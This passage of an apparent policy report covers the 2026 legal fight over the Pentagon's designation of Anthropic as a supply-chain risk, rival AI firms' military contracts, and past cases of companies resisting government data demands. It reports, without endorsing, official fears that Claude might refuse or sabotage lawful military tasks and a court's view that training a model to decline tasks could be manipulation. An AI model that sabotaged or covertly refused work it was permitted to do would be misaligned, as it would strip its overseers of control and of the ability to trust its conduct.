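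But the majority did not apply the second restraint strictly. The Pentagon could perhaps have banned Claude from weapons and battle planning and left contractors free to use it elsewhere. The court accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each contractor's uses. If that reason is enough, the restraint will seldom stop a Secretary who wants to act quickly.

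In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling and argues that Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves government contractors less certain of what might count as a risk.

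### Where the courts actually disagree

The two rulings are compatible on the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Both courts accept that the Pentagon may stop buying Claude, and Lin's injunction did not require the Pentagon to keep using Anthropic's products.

Lin and Katsas do disagree on whether the government acted because of Anthropic's public criticism or because of the refused contract term. Lin found that it acted because of the criticism. Katsas agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but saw no sign that this advocacy had caused the exclusion.

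The courts differed partly because they were reviewing different acts. Lin considered the President's insults and the order to contractors, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the section 4713 designation. They also described the speech differently. The D.C. Circuit majority contrasted the refused term with Anthropic's long-standing support for more AI regulation. Lin focused more on Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations, which Michael specifically held against the company in his memo. Both designations drew on that memo, so the rulings still partly conflict even though the courts reviewed different acts.

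The ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's view. Amodei had already published his essay and given his interview when Hegseth offered to drop the matter if Anthropic accepted the clause by Friday. That suggests the refusal triggered the government's response. But the refusal does not explain why the response was so severe. A Pentagon concerned only about its supply chain would have had no reason to ban Claude from the housing finance regulator or to stop a boot maker from using it. The public criticism better explains those measures, which are the ones Lin blocked.

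The courts also differed on due process. Lin cited a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier that required the government to give the Chinese company Hesai notice before labelling it a Chinese military company. The majority in the Anthropic case held that the Pentagon could act first because it needed to move quickly. The Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, and Hegseth had considered and rejected the company's response by 3 June. The majority reasoned that because Anthropic had failed to change his mind then, it could not show that an earlier hearing would have helped. This assumes that Hegseth would have been no more open to persuasion before he publicly declared his decision final.

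### The cost to Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other customers connected with the Pentagon. It estimated that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". Anthropic prepared these forecasts for a lawsuit in which it had to prove serious harm, but Lin noted that the government had not rebutted them.

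The losses so far were smaller. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, and some investors were worried. Defence contractors began reviewing their use of Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defence.

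The government replied that Anthropic's revenue and valuation had grown after the designation. Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been protecting the company since 26 March. She was right that the growth was no evidence of how a full boycott would have affected it. But no court had suspended the section 4713 designation, which barred contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work throughout that period. Anthropic could evidently grow without much of its defence business, at least while it was free to sell to everyone else.

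Anthropic's defence business did suffer. By June the Pentagon claimed to have moved most of its AI workflows to other models, and the deadline for removing Claude passed in early September. After the appeals court's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that takes this advice may drop Claude even from work the designation does not cover, because banning a product is easier than proving that nobody used it on a military project.

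Fifteen groups filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil liberties organisations and employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google. One brief, by a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, supported the government.

### Mythos

The government still wanted Anthropic's technology while calling the company a threat. On 7 April Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new Mythos model for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software. It had already briefed senior officials, and it later gave government partners access and committed substantial resources to the work without charging national security customers. On 17 April Amodei and White House officials discussed working together, in talks Anthropic called "productive and constructive".

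News reports cited in Lin's order said that NASA and the National Security Agency, a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, had begun using Mythos. In late August the government was still discussing further collaboration with Anthropic in several sensitive areas. It gave Lin no evidence explaining why it would do this with a company it believed might sabotage its systems.

Officials were prepared to manage the risk of using Mythos when they wanted it enough, although Hegseth's written determinations had said that nothing short of exclusion was reasonably available. Their use of it does not by itself prove that the Pentagon's fears were false, since a government can distrust a supplier and still need it. A refusal would also be less dangerous when searching software for flaws than when directing a battle.

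### What remains undecided

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling would expose American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). While the request was pending, Morse wrote that the full court would probably take the case because it had reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

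The government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to put the case on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so its judges had not considered the dispute when Lin issued her final decision. The losing side in the Ninth Circuit or the full D.C. Circuit could ask the Supreme Court to step in, and the litigation may last for years. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but it cannot enforce Hegseth's order barring contractors from all dealings with Anthropic.

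## What did other AI developers do when one refused?

Anthropic's competitors accepted the Pentagon's terms while Anthropic was refusing them. By 23 February 2026, the day before Hegseth's ultimatum, Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems. OpenAI announced an agreement on 27 February, within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and by May the Pentagon had eight suppliers for its classified networks. Yet OpenAI and Microsoft objected to the government's treatment of Anthropic, as did dozens of employees at OpenAI and Google.

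### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since June 2025, but only for unclassified work. The Pentagon pressed it to go further as the quarrel with Anthropic got worse. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) quotes a source saying on 23 February that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", but they reached one four days later. Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) reports that Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed" and "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

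OpenAI named three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026): nobody may use its models for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or to make high-stakes decisions automatically, as in a "social credit" system. Two of these closely resemble Anthropic's limits. But the contract lets the Pentagon use the models for "all lawful purposes", the permission Anthropic had refused to give, and most of its restrictions refer to laws and policies that already applied. These laws and policies include the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomous weapons.

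OpenAI also kept technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. It uses what it calls a safety stack, which includes classifiers (small models that monitor a larger one and may block what it does). OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances are supposed to stay involved.

OpenAI changed the surveillance terms of its Pentagon contract within days. The original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", which did not cover personal data bought from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). Meanwhile, people uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the earlier rate, and Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States for a while, Glover (2026) reports in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*

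On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that does not allow its models to be "intentionally used" to carry out domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also records the Pentagon's understanding that this prohibits deliberately tracking Americans with purchased personal data. OpenAI added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would need a new agreement to use its services. The next day Axios reported that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics and consumer hardware work, still resigned on 7 March, saying that the lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got".

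### How the terms compare with Anthropic's

Anthropic has not published its draft contract, but Amodei (2026) explained what the company wanted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. OpenAI has published only extracts, so the comparison is incomplete.

| Subject | What Anthropic wanted | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | Broad use, with two exceptions | "All lawful purposes", with limits tied mostly to existing law and policy |
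| Surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance, even where it is legal | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Purchased data | Amodei's example of legal surveillance that AI makes dangerous | No deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No weapons that select and attack targets without a human, until they are reliable and have proper guardrails | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
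| High-stakes automated decisions | No separate limit | None where the same rules require a human to approve |
| Foreign intelligence | Allowed where lawful | Allowed under existing law, but not for agencies such as the NSA without a new agreement |

The terms differ most on weapons. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war. Directive 3000.09 requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Pentagon decides what is appropriate. OpenAI's clause may therefore prohibit very little that the Pentagon would otherwise do.

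OpenAI says the Pentagon could not escape the limits by changing its policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published extract only partly supports this. It cites a dated directive in requiring the Pentagon to test autonomous systems, but gives no date for the policies that determine when a human must be in control. The full contract might settle the question.

OpenAI and Anthropic were closer on surveillance. American agencies can legally buy personal data, so a promise not to track Americans with it goes beyond existing law. Amodei had raised this problem four days before OpenAI announced the new wording. Anthropic's refusal and the public support for it may have helped Americans get this protection through OpenAI's contract. Neither company asked for similar protection for foreigners.

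### Did OpenAI get more by agreeing?

OpenAI argues that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, whereas OpenAI would run its own safeguards and could check whether anyone had crossed its red lines. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, said the Pentagon had never asked the company to change how its models behaved. She said OpenAI could build a model to refuse whatever requests the company chose, as long as it didn't use contract terms to govern military operations. She thought technical controls were "often more reliable than contract clauses anyway".

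Software can block a forbidden request before it does harm, while a company relying on a contract may learn of a breach only months later. But OpenAI's controls work only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them. In a January memo, Hegseth told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law, thinks this could cover technical safeguards as well as contract terms. She asks whether the Pentagon or the safeguards would prevail if the safeguards blocked a lawful request. The General Services Administration has also drafted a rule for civilian agencies that would forbid AI systems from refusing work because of a supplier's own policies.

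Altman did not sound certain either. He told employees he hoped the quality of OpenAI's models would keep the government willing to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". In September the appeals court weakened his position when it ruled that training Claude to decline tasks could count as manipulation under the procurement statute. By that reasoning, OpenAI's safeguards could expose it to the same designation as Anthropic.

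The restriction to the cloud may also protect less than OpenAI suggests. The company says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself. But Glover relays remarks from an unnamed source who told The Verge that large models in the cloud do much of the identifying and tracking of targets. Mass surveillance needs so much data that it would almost have to run in the cloud.

Critics also object to particular words. The surveillance clause begins "Consistent with applicable laws", and Tillipman thinks this could limit the ban to whatever the government already considers illegal. The sentence about purchased data is some evidence against her reading because it prohibits something the government regards as legal. Her objection to "intentionally" is harder to answer, since an agency might collect information about Americans while looking for foreigners and say it did so unintentionally.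 The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* notes that in 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did "not wittingly" collect data on millions of Americans. Documents leaked a few months later showed that it routinely did.

OpenAI could terminate the contract if it believed the Pentagon had broken its terms, but that would not undo the use OpenAI objected to. Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier usually has to keep working during a dispute and seek money afterwards. Military AI deals often use a more flexible type of agreement, in which the parties negotiate their own remedies. OpenAI has not said which type it used.

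Outsiders cannot check much of this. When someone on X asked for the contract, Mulligan replied, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse commercially available data at scale, although a declassified 2022 report describes the government, including the Pentagon, collecting such data. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, told The Intercept he did not believe the contract excluded the NSA. Carson has a tie to Anthropic, which partly funds the political group he co-founded. Publishing the clause would settle the matter without readers having to trust either him or Mulligan.

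### What the other suppliers accepted

xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard before the Pentagon punished Anthropic. Neither xAI nor the Pentagon has published the contract, so it might contain conditions, but nobody has reported any comparable to OpenAI's.

Nvidia, best known for its AI chips, also makes AI models. It agreed not to restrict the Pentagon through any usage policy or model licence beyond what American law requires, according to a person familiar with the deal cited in a Bloomberg report republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). The terms explicitly cover the development of autonomous weapons. They also include a promise to respect Americans' civil liberties, but no stated way to monitor it. If this account from one unnamed source is accurate, Nvidia gave up much more than OpenAI did.

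On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes all the agreements as permitting "lawful operational use". A spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies were still settling the details (*Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI*, 2026).

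Two months later Warren complained that the Pentagon had still given Congress almost no information about the terms. She asked Hegseth whether all eight contracts were the same and whether any company had received an offer that Anthropic had not. The second question matters because if the Pentagon gave OpenAI a surveillance clause it had denied Anthropic, it becomes harder to argue that military necessity required Anthropic's exclusion. Warren also cited a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to give way.

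### Opposing the penalty

When asked whether Anthropic should be designated a supply-chain risk, OpenAI answered "No" and said it had told the government so. It had also asked the Pentagon to try to resolve the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and to offer the same terms to every AI developer. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press, and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them.

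Microsoft (2026) went further and submitted a brief on 10 March supporting Anthropic's request for a temporary restraining order against the government. Less than two months later, Microsoft was on the Pentagon's list of suppliers. These positions are consistent, since a company can want the Pentagon's business and also want to be able to decline it safely. But by taking the contracts, OpenAI and Microsoft made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic.

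Employees had more freedom to take sides. By 27 February more than 200 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter supporting limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued, 38 employees of the two companies, including Jeff Dean, filed a brief in the San Francisco case in a personal capacity. They warned that punishing Anthropic would damage American competitiveness in AI (Zeff, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*, 2026). They called the designation "an improper and arbitrary use of power" and argued that it would discourage experts from discussing the technology's dangers. The employees also filed a brief in the D.C. Circuit on 13 March.

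Judge Lin cited the San Francisco brief when she found that the penalties would deter people from speaking. The government had not disputed that point, so the brief probably made little difference to the result. It did show that senior people at competing companies would publicly defend Anthropic's right to refuse, even though their employers were not refusing.

### How much difference can one refusal make?

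Suppose a government needs one supplier, five companies could do the job, and each refuses with probability 0.8, whatever the others do. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, so the government has about a 67 percent chance of finding a supplier. With ten companies, that chance rises to about 89 percent.

If the companies instead decide together, still refusing with probability 0.8, the government succeeds 20 percent of the time, however many companies there are. To get the same result when deciding separately, each company would have to refuse with a probability of about 0.96 if there were five companies, or about 0.98 if there were ten.

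Real companies differ in how willing they are to refuse. Altman told his staff that at least one competitor, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively say, "We'll do whatever you want." If one capable supplier is certain to accept, the government is certain to find one, whatever the others do.

Companies also watch one another. After one of the five refuses, there is about a 59 percent chance that at least one of the remaining four will agree, if each still refuses with probability 0.8. If the government punishes the first company severely enough to lower that probability to 0.5, the chance rises to 94 percent. The 0.5 is invented, but the example shows why a government might penalise a company it no longer needs. A public refusal could also have the opposite effect, by giving employees and customers of the other companies a standard to hold those companies to.

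The calculation leaves out the quality of the replacements and the time needed to switch. According to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*, officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude and expected replacing Claude to be difficult. OpenAI's tools were still not running on classified networks in early May, more than two months after its deal, while the military was using Claude in the war with Iran. Anthropic's refusal therefore caused the Pentagon real difficulty, even though other companies were willing to sell.

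The Pentagon's eight suppliers are not interchangeable replacements, either. Some mainly provide cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote in July. The calculation also treats every answer as a yes or a no, but OpenAI accepted with conditions. If those conditions hold, the government has a supplier but gets less than it asked for.

### Why the companies did not refuse together

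The employees' open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", accused the Pentagon of playing the companies off against each other by making each afraid "that the other will give in". According to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*, the signatories argued that this tactic worked only if the companies did not know each other's positions.

It would help a company to know what the others will do, but it would still be tempted to accept. When one company refuses, the others share its business. If four out of five refuse, the fifth can have all the business, probably on good terms. Breaking a joint refusal therefore becomes more profitable as more companies join, and each participant has to trust competitors that want the same customers and engineers.

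A formal agreement might also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. Companies can each decide independently not to sell to the Pentagon, even after reading another company's public refusal, but they run a legal risk if they agree to refuse together. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington, D.C., had jointly stopped taking cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would mean better representation, but the Supreme Court held the boycott illegal.

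AI developers would have a better antitrust defence if they were jointly refusing dangerous uses rather than demanding more money. In 1982 the Supreme Court protected a civil rights boycott of white merchants in Mississippi, partly because its purpose was political. But the boycotters were customers seeking equal treatment, whereas AI developers would be competitors agreeing on the terms they offered a buyer. The Court also rejected a public safety defence in 1978, when an engineers' association tried to justify its ban on competitive bidding. It is uncertain how a court would treat an agreement on usage limits.

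Even talking publicly about restraint can bring a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. The claim may fail, because similar public statements do not prove an agreement. But the lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage executives from saying what their competitors should refuse to do.

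Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could hold safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. A waiver for safety talks might not cover an agreement to withhold models from the Pentagon, and any waiver would have to come from the government the companies intended to refuse. The companies have more freedom to lobby Congress together, because courts generally protect joint lobbying from antitrust claims. A law against mass surveillance with AI, for example, would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model.

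## How often do firms refuse, and what happens to those that lose?

Apple, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic could all afford a long dispute and were free to talk about it, so their refusals are weak evidence of how companies usually respond to their governments' demands. Companies that are poorer or under secrecy orders may refuse more often or much less often, but outsiders would seldom hear of it.

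### The companies' own figures

Large technology companies publish transparency reports that count government requests for customers' data. In the second half of 2025, Apple received 16,809 requests from American authorities about customers' accounts and produced some data in 91 percent of cases. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts 5,587 American demands for consumers' data in the same period, but gives outcomes only worldwide. Google's *Global requests for user information* also gives worldwide totals. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found that Google had reported 28,622 subpoenas in the United States in the first half of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic publish similar reports with far smaller numbers.

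| Company | What the figure covers | Requests | Some data produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | US requests about accounts, July–December 2025 | 16,809 | 91% |
| Apple | US requests about devices, July–December 2025 | 5,745 | 84% |
| Microsoft | Consumer requests worldwide, July–December 2025 | 27,412 | 66% |
| Google | Requests worldwide, January–June 2024 | 236,520 | 82% |
| OpenAI | Requests other than emergencies, July–December 2025 | 299 | 70% |
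| Anthropic | Requests for content or account details, July–December 2025 | 22 | 41% |

Apple challenged or rejected at least part of 3,043 of the American account requests, or 18 percent. It provided no data in only 1,533 cases, so it must have provided some data for at least 1,510 of the requests it challenged, about half. It cannot have refused more than 9 percent of all the requests outright.

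Microsoft rejected 21 percent of its worldwide requests and found no data for another 13 percent. Many rejections are procedural rather than principled, because the request lacks a signature, carries the wrong date or should have gone to another company. Demands like the one Microsoft fought over Ireland have become ordinary, and its report lists 115 American warrants in six months for messages and files stored abroad.

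Most requests are lawful and routine. Police often ask Apple about a device because its owner has reported it stolen, and Google's *Requests for User Information FAQs* explains that most of its requests come from criminal investigations. We would expect a company that obeys reasonable laws to have a high compliance rate, so a high rate reveals almost nothing about how the company treats improper demands. If one request in a hundred were improper, a company that refused only those would publish a compliance rate just one percentage point lower than a company that refused none.

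### What the reports leave out

The ordinary figures also exclude national security orders, which American law lets companies report only in broad bands. Apple received between 500 and 999 orders for customers' content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in the second half of 2025. These orders covered at least 77,500 accounts, whereas all 16,809 ordinary account requests covered 52,948 accounts. A company may never disclose that it received a particular order of this kind. Much ordinary police work is also secret. Microsoft received secrecy orders with 32 percent of the American demands sent to it, and it cannot tell the customer about a demand while such an order lasts.

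Refusals can be just as hard to see. In September 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) sent Meta subpoenas to identify people whose Facebook and Instagram accounts tracked immigration agents in Pennsylvania. Meta answered that ICE had no statutory authority to ask. The public learned of this through a lawsuit for government records, according to Techdirt's *Some Tech Companies Have Privately Pushed Back On ICE Subpoenas* (2026). But in October Meta told the users it would comply unless they went to court within ten days. They did, and ICE eventually withdrew the subpoenas.

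ICE had used administrative subpoenas, which an agency can issue without a judge. If a company refuses to comply, the agency must either give up or persuade a court to enforce the subpoena, so the company risks little by refusing at first. *A List of ICE Subpoenas to Tech Companies* (Trujillo, 2026) counts 21 that Reddit received from ICE's parent agency, the Department of Homeland Security, in the second half of 2025. Reddit objected to three that concerned critics of ICE, and the department withdrew them. In the first half of 2026, Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas about similar posts. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that prosecutors withdrew or abandoned all four.

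The Intercept (2025) found that Google gave ICE data about Amandla Thomas-Johnson, a Cornell graduate student, before telling him about the subpoena, so he had no chance to contest it. Homeland Security has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without a judge's approval since January 2025, according to Whittaker, and nobody outside the government knows how many of them companies questioned. By October 2026, Google, Meta and others were resisting ICE's broader demands more firmly, according to Hindustan Times' *Tech Giants Ramp Up Resistance to ICE* (2026).

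### Qwest

People often cite the telephone company Qwest as an example of what happens to a firm that refuses American intelligence agencies. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the NSA had been collecting Americans' call records from large telephone companies since 2001, and that Qwest had refused to take part because it doubted the programme was legal. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, Qwest's former chief executive, said Nacchio had refused because the NSA offered no warrant or other legal process.

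The claim that the government punished Qwest rests on Nacchio's own account. In court papers unsealed in October 2007, he said the NSA had first approached him in February 2001, before the September 11 attacks, and had withheld lucrative contracts after he refused. He had a strong motive to say this. In April 2007 a jury had convicted him of insider trading for selling $52 million of shares while he knew that Qwest might miss its revenue targets, and his public optimism would have looked more honest if he had been expecting secret government contracts. The jury did not hear that argument, an appeals court upheld the conviction, and no court found that the government had retaliated.

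Qwest stayed in business until a competitor bought it in 2011. Its quarrel with the NSA did far less visible damage than an accounting scandal that forced it to restate billions of dollars of revenue.

### Yahoo's secret case

Yahoo's case is much better documented. In 2007 Congress passed a temporary law letting the government order companies to hand over the communications of people believed to be abroad, without a separate warrant for each person. Yahoo refused to comply and argued before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, that the orders violated the Fourth Amendment. The amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the country, so Yahoo had to rely largely on the rights of Americans, even though the government was targeting people abroad.

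Yahoo lost in April 2008. When it still did not comply, the government asked the court to fine it at least $250,000 a day and to double the rate every week. The fines would have totaled at least $26.25 million after four weeks and passed $7 billion, roughly Yahoo's revenue for all of 2007, in week 12.

Yahoo began complying in May while it appealed, and it lost the appeal in August. The court published a censored version of its decision in January 2009 without naming the company. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until June 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents, and the threatened fine became public in September 2014. For almost five years, anyone counting the American companies that had fought their government in court would have missed Yahoo. During that time, the government had a precedent it could use against other companies.

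### Lavabit

Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas, had about 400,000 users, including Snowden. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order for information about his traffic. Lavabit used the same encryption keys to protect all its users' connections, and the government soon demanded those keys. Prosecutors promised to filter out everyone except their target, but the keys would have let the FBI read everybody's traffic.

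Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, offered to collect the target's data himself for $3,500. Prosecutors wanted it in real time and did not want to depend on him. After a judge ordered him to surrender the encryption keys, Levison printed them across 11 pages in type too small for the FBI to use in practice. The judge then fined him $5,000 a day until he produced a usable copy. He gave in after two days, but on 8 August he shut the service down, which kept the FBI from using the keys on new messages and cut off his customers' email without warning.

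Levison had appeared at an early hearing without a lawyer. In April 2014 an appeals court upheld the penalties because he had not properly raised his main arguments in the lower court, so the appeals court never decided whether the government could demand the keys. Prosecutors later cited this ruling against Apple, which could have afforded to argue those points properly from the start.

### Russia and South Korea

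Pavel Durov, founder of the Russian social network VKontakte, published what he said were demands from the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security agency. By his account, the FSB asked in December 2013 for the personal data of people using the site to organise protests in Ukraine. He refused, and sold his 12 percent stake in January 2014. He later said that owning it would have made it harder for him to resist.

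VKontakte removed Pavel Durov as chief executive in April 2014, and he left Russia. He said two businessmen close to the Kremlin now controlled the company. An investment fund that owned 48 percent of it also accused him of using VKontakte's resources to build Telegram, his messaging app, so the state may have had help from shareholders who wanted him gone anyway. VKontakte carried on without him, and Russian rights groups have since documented many prosecutions of people for what they posted there.

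South Korea's Kakao refused more openly. In September 2014 prosecutors announced a campaign against online rumours, days after President Park Geun-hye complained about insults directed at her. Users of Kakao's messaging app, KakaoTalk, feared surveillance and began moving to Telegram. On 13 October the company's co-chief executive, Lee Sirgoo, announced that Kakao had stopped carrying out wiretap warrants and said he would accept punishment if this broke the law. Judges had approved those warrants, so Kakao went further than Apple or Microsoft, which had asked judges to cancel the orders against them.

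Kakao's refusal lasted about a year. In October 2015 it agreed to cooperate again, but it would hide the names of everyone in a group chat except the suspect unless prosecutors made a further request. A month later prosecutors charged Lee over child sexual abuse material that users had shared on another Kakao service. Some Koreans suspected revenge, though nobody proved it. A court later acquitted him.

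Kakao's legal objection was stronger than its surrender suggested. South Korean law defined wiretapping as intercepting messages while they were being sent, but Kakao had been saving messages on its servers and handing them over every few days. In October 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that a wiretap warrant did not allow this, and Kakao stopped the practice again.

### How far Chinese companies can refuse

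China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse to hand over customers' data. His promise is hard to test, because there is no public record of a Chinese company challenging a security agency's demand in court. Chinese companies may be bargaining in private, but outsiders can't count how often they succeed.

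Chinese technology firms have had some room to resist other parts of the state. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent had declined to give their customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company backed by the central bank. That room shrank quickly after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators in October 2020. Within days, authorities stopped a $37 billion share sale by Ant, the finance company he controlled, and they later forced it to reorganise its business, including its handling of credit data. Ma gave up control of Ant in 2023.

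The regulators also had ordinary reasons to act, since Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans while keeping only about 2 percent of them on its own books. The episode is therefore weak evidence that regulators punished Ant for refusing to share data, and better evidence that a very rich Chinese company could not do what Anthropic did and delay the state's decision by going to court.

### Companies that gave way

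After the September 11 attacks, American telephone companies helped the NSA intercept communications without the usual court orders. The *New York Times* revealed the surveillance in December 2005. A month later the Electronic Frontier Foundation sued AT&T, and about 40 lawsuits against telephone companies and the government followed. Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, said the company had installed equipment in San Francisco that copied internet traffic and sent it to a room controlled by the NSA.

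In July 2008 Congress told judges to dismiss lawsuits against telephone companies that had helped with government surveillance if the attorney general certified that the company had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. Supporters argued that the companies had acted in good faith during an emergency and might hesitate to help in the next one without protection. They also thought it unfair to make a company pay for the government's legal mistake. Opponents replied that the lawsuits were one of the few ways to find out whether the surveillance had been legal. A judge dismissed the cases against the companies in 2009. The law removed the main financial risk of cooperating, but it gave no benefit to a company that had refused.

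Apple has also yielded to a foreign government. In 2017 a Chinese law began requiring companies to store certain data inside the country, and in February 2018 Apple moved its Chinese customers' iCloud accounts to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. It moved the encryption keys to China too, though it says it still controls them. The *New York Times* reported in 2021 that Apple had given Chinese authorities the contents of no accounts in the three years before the law, and had provided contents in nine cases in the three years after it.

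The number has since grown sharply. In the second half of 2025 alone, Apple gave mainland Chinese authorities customers' content in response to 293 of 441 account requests, and challenged three. Apple challenged a similarly small share of British requests, 19 out of 3,296, so the low number of challenges does not by itself prove intimidation. But Apple almost never gave British police content in response to these ordinary requests, and the warrants that do obtain content there come under a treaty with the United States. In China, Apple's decision to move the data made requests for content much easier to fulfil.

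On 2 October 2025 Apple removed ICEBlock, an app that let people report sightings of ICE agents nearby, from its App Store. Attorney General Pam Bondi said the Justice Department had demanded the removal that day. Apple said law enforcement had told it about safety risks. Officials cited a shooting at an ICE building in Dallas a week earlier and said the gunman had searched for apps that tracked agents. The app's developer, Joshua Aaron, compared it to apps that warn drivers of speed traps, and in December he sued the officials, alleging that they had violated his right to free speech. Apple complied within hours, though there was no court order and it could have waited for one, as it had in San Bernardino.

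### Why some companies survived

All the companies that refused stayed in business except Lavabit. Several survived by giving in, and VKontakte survived under managers who no longer refused. A company's survival is therefore a poor measure of whether its refusal lasted.

Wealth helped companies that could reach an independent court, because they could hire lawyers who raised the right arguments early and could absorb a modest fine. Levison lacked those advantages, and $5,000 a day was a lot for a business of his size. But wealth did not protect Yahoo from a fine that doubled every week, because a government can set that kind of penalty high enough to ruin anyone. Reddit succeeded with much less money than Google because prosecutors backed down before they had to justify their demands to a judge.

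The consequences of losing also depended on how a company's systems were designed. Yahoo and Microsoft could hand over one customer's messages without exposing everyone else's. Lavabit's keys opened all its users' traffic, so Levison had to choose between exposing all of them and closing. A company can also avoid holding readable data. Raphael Auphan, an executive at Proton, argues in The Next Web (2025) that governments will keep getting people's data from large technology companies until those companies encrypt it more widely. Proton sells encrypted services and profits if customers agree, but his point fits Apple, which could read iCloud backups though not locked phones.

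Customers and publicity also gave companies some protection. Kakao's users could leave within minutes, so the company also took a risk if it obeyed the government. Yahoo could not tell its customers that it was fighting for them and got no such support. In Russia, money and users were not enough to protect Durov, because the shareholders could replace him. A fine would have left him in charge and able to appeal, but once he had lost his job, the FSB no longer needed his consent.

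## Does a refusal show loyalty or commercial interest?

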